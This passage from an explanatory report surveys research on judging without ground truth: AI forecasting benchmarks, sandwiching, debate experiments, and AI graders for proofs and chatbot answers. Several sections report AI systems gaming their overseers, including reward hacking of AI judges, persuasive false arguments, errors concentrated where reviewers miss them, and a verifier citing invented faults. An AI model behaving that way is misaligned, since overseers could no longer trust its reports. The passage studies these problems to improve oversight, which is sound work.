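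Their own system also learns to look for evidence. It searches a news archive that contains only articles published by the date of the forecast, and it forecasts the same event at several dates. The researchers trained it on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, all of which took place after the release of the underlying model, so it couldn't have memorised the results. On events from March to May 2026, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one test and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another, about 14% in each case. (These figures are high because the questions often had several possible answers and this version of the score adds up the squared gaps for all of them.)

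Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a model on a single result can teach it to rationalise that result. For example, a model that gave bad reasons for expecting an upset gets a high reward if the upset happens. Training on many events averages out this kind of luck.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones on ordinary questions about world events. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google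 DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The institute lists this among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Contests between people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time avoid that problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth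 in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, which anyone could enter.

Outcome-based training explains only part of the progress in AI forecasting. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. Much of the progress comes from better general models, which Astral Codex Ten puts only about six months behind the specialised systems. Developers also use outcomes to improve the specialised systems by giving an AI a snapshot of past information, changing its instructions and checking whether its forecasts of events that have since resolved get better. They can repeat this test on the same events, which wouldn't work with human forecasters because they would remember what happened.

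About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price, itself a consensus, from ten days before their answers are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that a forecaster who copied this price would score 70.9 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. The benchmark's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it exactly.

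Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none was reliably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi came closest, about five points above the copying score. Outcome scoring can therefore still reward someone for repeating a consensus when the consensus is good. Unlike reciprocal scoring, though, it also rewards a forecaster who correctly thinks the market is wrong and says so.

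AI forecasters may share the superforecasters' blind spot about AI, since they often work the same way. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a human forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes AI forecasters' main advantage as the ability to base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. That method may have failed on AI progress. The obvious remedy is to train them on recent outcomes in AI, but those outcomes are few and closely related.

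### When outcomes come late, seldom or never

More than three years after the 2022 tournament began, only 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the next batch resolves in 2030. The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose views on the long-term ones to trust. So far it hasn't, because accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of views about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. For every risk, the correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk was close to zero.

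Tetlock et al. (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, recommend adding reciprocal scoring for questions like these. It would give people a reason to work on questions whose outcomes will come too late to reward them. But the argument for it depends on the reference group's record, and superforecasters have no record on events a century away. Organisers could ask each person for a personal forecast and a guess of the group's forecast, and pay only for the guess. Forecasters then wouldn't have to hide a disagreement to earn the bonus. When some of the questions resolve, organisers could check whether the people who disagreed were right. However, nobody would be paid for effort on the personal forecast.

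Waiting for results is also a problem in training AI. A developer who uses old questions has to make sure that the model hasn't already read the answers, so each new model makes some old questions unusable. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by having a model forecast events that are still open and rewarding it when they resolve, which limits it to events that resolve soon. Ye and colleagues got 3,965 forecasting tasks from their 1,028 events, but repeated forecasts of one event add less than their number suggests because they share a single result. If that result was a fluke, all the tasks about that event reward the wrong answer.

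Some questions have no outcome. A government deciding whether to require masks needs to know how many deaths there would be with the rule and without it, but only one of these will happen. Conditional forecasts can mislead here. Karger and colleagues note that a forecaster who believes masks save lives might still expect more deaths if the government requires them, because governments are more likely to do so in a severe epidemic.

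Astral Codex Ten describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to get real answers to such questions from Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what the decision caused. Skill at forecasting the game may not carry over to governments and epidemics, but it at least shows whether a forecaster can tell a cause from a sign.

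Even with plenty of outcomes, people who answer easy questions get better Brier scores. A perfect forecaster of coin tosses says 50% and scores 0.25. Someone who says 90% for events that happen 98% of the time is miscalibrated but gets a better score of about 0.03. On any one question, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, but if they can choose questions, they do best by picking those that are nearly settled. The Good Judgment Project let people choose, so its researchers compared each forecaster only with others who had answered the same question, and left out anyone who had answered 30 or fewer in a year.

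ForecastBench instead subtracts the market's squared error on each question. Dominus found that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the average forecaster does better relative to the market when the market price is closer to 50%. Correcting for this would barely change the superforecasters' result. But on half of the market questions, the price was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so much of the test covers questions whose outcomes already seemed nearly certain.

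## Lay judges of expert-level answers in sandwiching and debate experiments

Forecasting tournaments found superforecasters by scoring thousands of amateurs' predictions against what later happened. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed a similar search for "superjudges", people who can tell good arguments from bad ones even in subjects they don't know. They were thinking of future AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A developer who trains such a system on people's verdicts rewards it for convincing them. If false arguments convince people as well as true ones do, the system can learn to use false arguments.

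### How to recognise a good judge

Irving and Askell suggest screening judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, with those of people who had more time, or with known expert judgment. All of these comparisons measure agreement, so they could reject a judge who is right when the others are wrong. Comparison with people who had more time is probably the safest, because it catches hasty mistakes, but people who hold a false belief may keep it however long they think. Irving and Askell also warn that knowing a subject may be quite different from judging a debate about it well, and that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

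They would prefer filters that work without a source of truth, but researchers need one to test a filter. So they propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge doesn't. Researchers could then see whether people who judge well in one subject also judge well in another. If not, a good record on checkable questions is weak evidence that someone will judge well on questions nobody can check, just as superforecasters' record on politics was a poor guide to the accuracy of their forecasts about AI.

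### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way, now known as *sandwiching*, to run such tests on real AI models. The model's knowledge of a task falls between that of a less informed group of people and a more informed one.

1. Researchers choose a task, such as giving health advice, on which the model could do better than lay people but not better than doctors.
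2. Lay people supervise the model with whatever method the researchers want to test. They might have it explain its answers in simpler terms, or have a second copy criticise them.
3. Experts stay out of this stage completely, and none of their labels go into the training.
4. At the end, experts grade the results. The method works if lay supervision produced answers as good as expert supervision would have.

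Excluding the experts lets the test simulate tasks on which the model outperforms everyone, because a method that needs doctors' labels can't help once no doctor knows the answer. One critic replied that people have faced this problem for centuries without solving it well. For example, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve may rely on a lawyer who doesn't know the business, and the two together usually get a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer.

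The experts who grade the results at the end are still a weak point, because their grades are expert labels. A method that made lay people more accurate than the experts would look worse than one that only brought them to the experts' level, as with evaluators A and B in the 100-case example.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related problem in comments on a draft of the proposal. He saw value in building a system that doesn't fool easily fooled people, then having people who are harder to fool check it, but only if researchers don't make too many attempts or use too capable a system. If they test fifty methods and keep the one with the highest grade, they select partly for whatever impresses the graders, including agreement with the graders' mistakes. Another critic expected a project judged only by human feedback to produce work that looks good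 to people without being good. Cotra agreed that this was a major danger, but thought trying to close the gap between lay and expert supervision could help researchers find a solution.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by using questions with trustworthy answers and hiding those answers until the end. In an early sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people talk to a language model and then answer multiple-choice questions testing factual knowledge and reading comprehension, so an answer key replaced the expert graders. People with the model did better than either people or the model alone, which made the method look promising.

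Recent work has also replaced some of the people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that asks a non-expert a long series of simple questions about a website they want, then writes a professional specification for it. The score is the share of a hidden target document's requirements that the specification meets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score rose from 0.359 after an ordinary conversation to 0.554 with the system. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose only from 0.565 to 0.618.

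Zhou and colleagues used real websites and a language model to write the target documents before the test, so the target is known, as it is with a planted error. But another AI model played the non-expert in most of the tests, working from the target document, and a third did most of the grading. The simulated user therefore always had a definite goal, which real customers often lack. The researchers also tried the system with some human users and had people score some of the finished websites.

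### How debate is meant to help a lay judge

In *debate*, two AI systems defend different answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so each system learns to look for flaws in the other's case. The judge only has to recognise which side's claims fail under scrutiny, which may be possible even for a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone. Advocates hope that it is easier to refute a lie than to tell one convincingly.

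Irving and Askell built a simple version of debate for people. Both debaters see a photograph of a dog, but the judge doesn't. The honest debater marks the outline of a long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest debater answers that part of the cat's head would then have to be in a certain spot, where there is only brick. At the end, each side can reveal one pixel, the only evidence in the debate that can't be a lie. The honest debater can force the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller areas until one pixel settles the matter. In informal play the honest debater usually won, though Irving and Askell caution that human liars give themselves away in ways that an AI might not.

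A trial with questions from theoretical computer science went less well. A lay person who had watched the whole debate misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

Debate has an advantage over a vote when experts share an error. One debater with a sound objection can win even if every expert holds the opposite view, and training gives debaters a reason to find such objections. But a judge who shares the experts' false belief may reject the objection, so the result depends on the judge's blind spots instead of the experts'. Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies, correcting judges who are willing to change their minds when shown a bias and misleading those who welcome arguments that reinforce it.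 They don't know which kind of judge most people would be.

### Debates before human judges

The early results depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters see the text but hid it from the judges, and debate then did better than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger AI consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. Debaters optimised to be more persuasive made judges more accurate.

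In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already had opinions, whereas those earlier judges could hardly have held views about a story they hadn't read. They asked judges to assess factual claims about COVID-19, and recruited some who accepted the scientific consensus and some who were sceptical of it. Among those who accepted it, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy. When the consultant argued against these judges' initial beliefs, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Debate helped the sceptics less, though it reduced their overconfidence. Because the sceptics had more to correct, the result for debate is weaker than the other group's figures suggest.

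The largest recent experiment is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. Each of the 507 participants picked the statement they thought was true, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and picked again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Some of the AI judges in the table are much weaker than the debater.

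| Judge | What the judge read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
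| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The 16-point gain for single human judges is statistically significant, but it exaggerates what people learned, because they started well below 50%, the score for guessing. Ignoring the debate and tossing a coin would have raised their accuracy to about 50%, which is more than half of the gain. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, the gap between the final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, is only a little larger than its standard error. Debate probably helped, but people who had read one were still wrong about four times in ten.

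People also did much worse than AI models that hadn't read any debate. A lay person who accepted GPT-5.2's answer would have been right about 85% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that debate gives people better answers than they could get by asking an AI. Accepting an AI's answer would be no use if the AI were deceptive, however, which is the case debate is designed for.

Confident judges were right more often. Among people who had read a debate, including those who went on to discuss it in groups, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. That group made up just over a quarter of the judges. A trainer could use only the confident verdicts, but would then have no verdict on most questions. Discussion among judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

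### Debates before AI judges

Reading a debate significantly improved only one of the AI judges in the table, GPT-5.2, and seriously misled the weakest, Gemma. One likely reason is that most of the models could already answer correctly, so a debate had little to add and gave the false side a chance to sway them toward the wrong answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker AI judges on tasks with checkable answers. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

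Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on panels and told each to start with a true or a false belief. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who started with the true belief gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those who started with the false belief adopted it 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. The judges on these mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the mix of models may not be the only cause of the benefit. Requiring three copies of the same model to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

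Training a model through debate tests debate harder than asking for single verdicts does, because the debaters have time to learn what persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker AI judge supervised a stronger model on mathematical problems. Debate led to less *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting the judge instead of solving the problem, than ordinary training on an AI judge's verdicts. But accuracy levelled off below what training on checkable answers can reach. The researchers think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Limiting arguments to at most 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

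### When judges know the AI's answer

In consultancy experiments, the adviser is wrong half the time by design, so trusting it is a bad strategy. Real AI systems are usually right, and the people checking them know it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared oversight methods with deferring to a model that is right 75% of the time. Participants were told the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

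In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. A computer program that checks Lojban grammar was the final grader for the Lojban questions. People first guessed alone and then questioned a 2023 model from OpenAI. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

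| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People with the model | 69% |
| People with the model and arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Each person got one question on which the model's own answer was wrong, 192 in all, and people got 72 of these right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the correct answer this time. In another 40, about one in five of the model's errors, people had caught it in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. On the other 576 questions, deferring to the model would have given the right answer every time, but the overall figures imply that people got about 100 wrong, so they lost more correct answers by departing from the model's answer than they gained.

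Reading both sides didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions the model got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. A judge who always defers to an AI catches none of its errors, so a developer who mainly wants to find those errors might still choose the two-sided version.

The second study gave people better conditions. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions over several weeks, for about 20 minutes each, with full internet access but no other AI tools. Everyone first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to lead a non-expert to something useful.

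After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong and even when they earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. An AI's wrong answer usually comes with several true statements, and checking those may lead someone to trust the conclusion too. The researchers point out that this could happen even if the judge never sees the AI's answer, as long as the judge can guess it. People checking whether an AI is safe to release, for example, know what it would say about itself.

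Ten other people answered the same questions without AI and averaged 73%, but their scores ranged much more widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. With 48 questions, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, so some of the top two's lead is probably skill, though the ten were not randomly assigned. The top two are the closest to superjudges in the experiment, and an agreement filter that used GPT-4's answers as the reference would have undervalued them. Recchia and colleagues fine-tuned a model on records of how these two did their research, but it did no better than the same model asked directly.

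Their paper also casts doubt on Bowman and colleagues' success with sandwiching. In the original data, people who got a factual question right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning the model helped people spot its mistakes, one would expect those who got the question right to have sent more messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest.

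That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person has no skill in judging arguments. Suppose people know the answer to 20% of the questions and the model is right on 70% of any set. Together they score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%. The advantage disappears as models learn what people know. The message counts don't prove this explanation, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. On the reading questions, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

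These experiments don't show whether practice would make people better judges. Each person in Carro and colleagues' experiment judged only one debate, and under Recchia and colleagues' instructions, people moved on to the next question without learning whether they had been right. An experiment with feedback would also need the AI to be wrong more often than it is in normal work. Otherwise people would mostly learn to agree with it, much as raters who saw few blast cells learned to say "not a blast".

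### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

In 2025 Irving, by then at AISI, and Benjamin Hilton proposed a way to design debates that would tolerate any blind spots that training can't remove from judges. They assume that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. The procedure accepts only conclusions that would still hold if people made that many errors.

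1. A *proponent* argues for a claim and a *challenger* tries to bring it down. They split the claim into smaller questions until they reach ones that a person can answer.
2. Before the debate, the challenger fixes a rule that picks out the questions on which it wants to reject people's answers. The rule can be a saved copy of the challenger, which looks at each question afresh and says whether to reject the answer.
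3. The organisers draw questions at random from an agreed pool and check that the rule covers no more than a fraction ε of them.
4. During the debate, whenever a question falls under the rule, the challenger can replace the human answer with any answer it likes.
5. The organisers accept the claim only if the proponent still wins.

The procedure works, in principle, because the challenger can pick the questions that people get wrong. If those make up no more than ε of the pool, the challenger can supply the correct answers to all of them. Every answer used in the debate is then true, so a false claim should lose.

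Suppose ε is 1% and the claim is that two drugs are safe to take together. The proponent has two separate arguments, one from chemistry and one from patient records, and either would be enough. If chemistry questions make up 0.6% of the pool and questions about records 0.7%, the challenger can overrule people on one kind but not both, so the claim stands. If the proponent had only the chemistry argument, the claim would fail even if it were true. The procedure therefore favours conclusions supported by several kinds of evidence.

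It can't handle an error that affects most cases, as the one shared by Meehl's psychologists did.

A reader of the proposal asked how to measure ε when many questions have no known answer. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes produce better answers for comparison. That would reveal careless mistakes, but not the ones that careful experts also make. Irving also suggested raising ε until the debates stop producing useful conclusions, then lowering it a little. This gives the most protection that still allows progress, but it is not guaranteed to be enough.

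Irving and Hilton acknowledge that choosing the pool is just as difficult. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose which questions to ask and could learn to ask mostly strange ones from that 1%. People would then be wrong on most of the questions in the debate, even though the assumption about the pool was still true. The organisers could instead use the questions that debaters actually ask as the pool. They can observe those questions, but would still have to assume that people rarely get them wrong.

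The challenger may also have too much power. Any one topic is a tiny part of all possible questions, so a challenger that sees the claim before choosing its rule may be able to overrule every human answer that bears on the claim. It could then defeat any true claim as well. The proposal is still a theoretical sketch, and its strongest result assumes debaters with unlimited ability.

### Errors that survive because reviewers miss them

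The worry that debaters will steer toward people's blind spots applies to any AI that learns from human approval. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI systems that do safety research, including research on whether the next AI system is safe to use. They argue that training on reviewers' verdicts concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the AI has no wish to deceive anyone.

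Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports, 100 of them contain a serious error, and reviewers notice 80 of the errors. Training penalises only those 80. If it works perfectly, the next 1,000 reports contain 20 errors and reviewers notice none of them. The reports are better than before, but they all pass review, so passing no longer helps distinguish sound reports from flawed ones. There could also be more than 20 errors, because training rewards hiding an error as much as correcting it. OpenAI's early summarisers, the "smart copiers", were a mild case of models learning what reviewers like.

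Bowkis and colleagues expect other features of AI research to make errors hard to find. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. One might give a file a name that reveals the test to the model being tested. AI systems also produce more work than people can read carefully, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Ten papers might each present evidence that a new system is safe but rely on one shared assumption, and a reader who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

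Bowkis and colleagues see debate as a possible remedy but not yet an adequate one. Splitting a hard question into smaller ones helps only if people can judge the smaller ones better, and experts will still disagree on some of them. Someone also has to combine the answers, and existing forms of debate have no good way to account for answers that are likely to be wrong together. In most sciences, later experiments expose errors that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues fear that errors in the review of a dangerous AI system could instead be exposed by the disaster the review was supposed to prevent.

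Their argument about what training should do is theoretical and doesn't show how large the effect is. To measure it, they suggest experiments in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. They also suggest giving non-experts and AI systems research problems that scientists solved after the AI's training data ends. The experimenters could then compare the answers with the scientists' results instead of asking a panel of experts which answer looked best.

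## AI graders trained on expert marks or on checkable answers

Developers can train an AI judge on experts' marks or on checkable answers. Mathematical proofs allow the closest comparison of the two, because a mathematician can mark a proof and a computer program can check it line by line.

### Judges that have to match their experts

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, an evaluation firm, builds AI judges to evaluate chatbots' answers about the news.

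1. Senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors, look at AI answers and explain how they would judge them.
2. A small in-house group turns these explanations into written standards, each with a rating scale.
3. Other experts independently label a set of answers by these standards, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. If the experts' agreement, corrected for chance, falls below 0.67, the group revises the standards.
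4. Engineers adjust the AI judge until it agrees with the settled labels about as well as the experts agree with each other, or until it stops improving.
5. The judge counts as ready if its F1 score is above 0.70 on labels that the engineers did not use for the adjustments.

The F1 score combines precision, the share of the judge's flags that the experts agree with, and recall, the share of the experts' flags that the judge finds:

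F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose experts call 20 of 100 answers biased, and the judge flags 25 answers, including 16 of those 20. The judge's precision is 0.64, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.71. It passes, even though it missed four biased answers and wrongly flagged nine by the experts' standard.

| What the judge decides | Agreement between two experts | Judge's F1 against settled labels |
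|---|---|---|
| Type of source an answer cites | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether the source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different measures, so a higher F1 doesn't mean that the judge beats the experts. These F1 scores are averages over the categories, weighted by how common each one is, so a judge can score well while missing a rare category. If 10% of sources were state-controlled, a judge that never flagged one would score 0.85, but its unweighted average would be only 0.47. Forum AI's judge has an unweighted average of 0.95, so it does find state-controlled sources.

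Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents write their own rubrics for source quality from a minimal description of the task. The calibrated judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents. But the experts' categories defined which sources were bad, and the agents had no labels to learn those categories from. The comparison shows that the judge learned the panel's standard, but not whether that standard picks out unreliable sources. One could test that by checking how often claims from each kind of source later proved false.

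Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, and that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have set a different target. They have not yet validated their judge of factual accuracy, which is the easiest of their three standards to test against something other than the panel's opinion. Until someone runs such tests, these judges have the same limitation as the statistical copies of Meehl's psychologists.

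Reweighting an AI judge's judgments of individual attributes can bring its overall verdicts closer to reference labels. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, and pick the better answer overall. Judges that picked different winners still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. The researchers then kept the attribute judgments and fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors likewise coded the features and a regression weighted them.

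The reference labels determine what the new weights favour. Longer answers tended to be preferred in one of the datasets and rejected in another, so judges fitted to the two would learn opposite preferences about length. Judges agreed least about some of the most important attributes. When they picked different winners, they agreed 92% of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 66% of the time about which had the more correct final answer, and new weights can't fix a judge's mistakes about correctness.

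### Judges rewarded for picking the right answer

To train that ability directly, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, built pairs of answers in which they knew which was better. For 5,000 mathematics problems, they paired an answer that reached the known solution with one that didn't. For 17,000 ordinary chatbot requests, they had a model alter the request and answer the altered version, and they used that answer as the worse one. It works like a planted error, because its main fault is that it responds to a different request.

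The judge reasons in writing before it picks an answer. It sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets a reward only if it picks the better answer both times. The swap matters because many AI judges favour the answer in a particular position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that one, Qwen 3 8B, picked the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Its verdicts were also highly repeatable, so a developer who checked only repeatability would have thought it one of the best.

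The table shows what the training did for a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences between chatbot answers | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Correct against incorrect answers, overall | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| – mathematics | 73.1% | 86.0% |
| – code | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 48.6% | 60.0% |

The judge became better at recognising correct answers but hardly any better at predicting what people like. It also improved on code, although all the checkable training questions were about mathematics. A smaller version with 8 billion parameters gained about equally on preferences and correctness (3.9 and 4.5 points), so the larger judge's uneven gains are not a general rule.

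Training on preferences has had the opposite weakness in at least one case, where it helped less with judging correctness than with judging whether an answer follows instructions. *VERA* (2026) describes a method that keeps updating a judge on preference data. Its larger judge scored 70.2% on tests of instruction following, compared with about 57% for the best rival training method. It scored 62.1% on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, compared with about 60.5%.

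### A test that separates good judges from agreeable ones

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* because they doubted that crowdsourced raters could reliably judge difficult code or mathematics in the time they had. They took questions with known answers, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept those it got right only some of the time. Each of the test's 350 pairs contains one right and one wrong answer from the same model, so a judge can't use differences in style to tell them apart.

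In 2024, many strong models, including GPT-4o itself, did only slightly better than guessing. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues gave newer models both this test and MT-Bench, an older test whose reference labels are human experts' preferences. Some of their results follow.

| Judge | Agreement with experts' preferences | Picked the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
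| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |

These five judges agree with the experts' preferences about equally often, but the best and worst are 30 points apart on correctness. After correcting for chance, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on preferences and twentieth on correctness. The two tests use different questions, which explains some of the contrast, and disagreement among the human experts probably limits how high any judge can score on MT-Bench. Still, a developer who chose a judge by its agreement with those experts would have had almost no reason to pay for one that was better at judging correctness.

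A high score on JudgeBench mostly shows that a judge can solve the problems itself. Tan and colleagues designed the test on the assumption that a model will struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones if it can't answer the question consistently. Newer models can probably answer most of the questions, so they can compare each answer with their own. The test doesn't measure how well they would judge answers to questions that are too hard for them, where debate and other forms of assisted judging are supposed to help.

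### Proofs marked by mathematicians

Training a judge on final answers doesn't directly teach it to assess reasoning. An answer that reaches the right number by a faulty argument counts as correct, and many mathematical problems ask for a proof and have no number to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company DeepSeek, report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. The team used expert marks instead.

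Mathematicians gave AI-written proofs of competition problems a mark of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fatally flawed. An AI grader, called the verifier, then learned to read a proof, list its faults and give a mark. The reward for the mark was

reward = 1 − |verifier's mark − expert's mark|

The verifier's best strategy under this rule is to give the median of the marks that experts might give. If most mathematicians would overlook a certain kind of gap, the verifier scores higher by overlooking it too.

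The rule also let the verifier earn the full reward for giving a bad proof the right mark but justifying it with a fault that didn't exist. To prevent this, mathematicians graded the verifier's criticisms as well, and the team trained a second model on those grades. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's score, so a correct mark of 0 justified by an invented fault now earned nothing.

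The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before. However, the second model produced those scores, so part of the gain could come from the verifier learning what that model accepts.

The team used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and took mathematicians longer to find, so the team automated the marking.

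1. The verifier examines the same proof many times.
2. When it reports a fault, the model checks that report several times. The report counts if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed reports support the lowest mark given, the proof gets that mark.
4. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof gets a 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to mathematicians.

In the last two rounds of training, these automatic marks entirely replaced the mathematicians' marks. Shao and colleagues report that, when they checked, the automatic marks matched expert judgment well.

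Repeated reading catches gaps that the verifier misses at random, but not gaps it misses every time. If the verifier detects a gap on one reading in ten, and the readings are independent, the chance that 64 readings all miss it is about 0.1%. If it never detects that kind of gap, all 64 readings miss it. The proof then gets a 1, and the next round of training trains the verifier to treat such proofs as complete.

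The final results show no sign of a large blind spot. The system rewrote its proofs until one passed all 64 readings or the attempts ran out, and mathematicians marked the best ones. They counted five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as solved. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, they gave the system 118 points out of 120, compared with 90 for the best student. Every proof that solved a problem completely had passed all 64 readings. But competition problems have known solutions, so markers can find faults in these proofs more easily than in new research.

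### What Lean settles and what it leaves open

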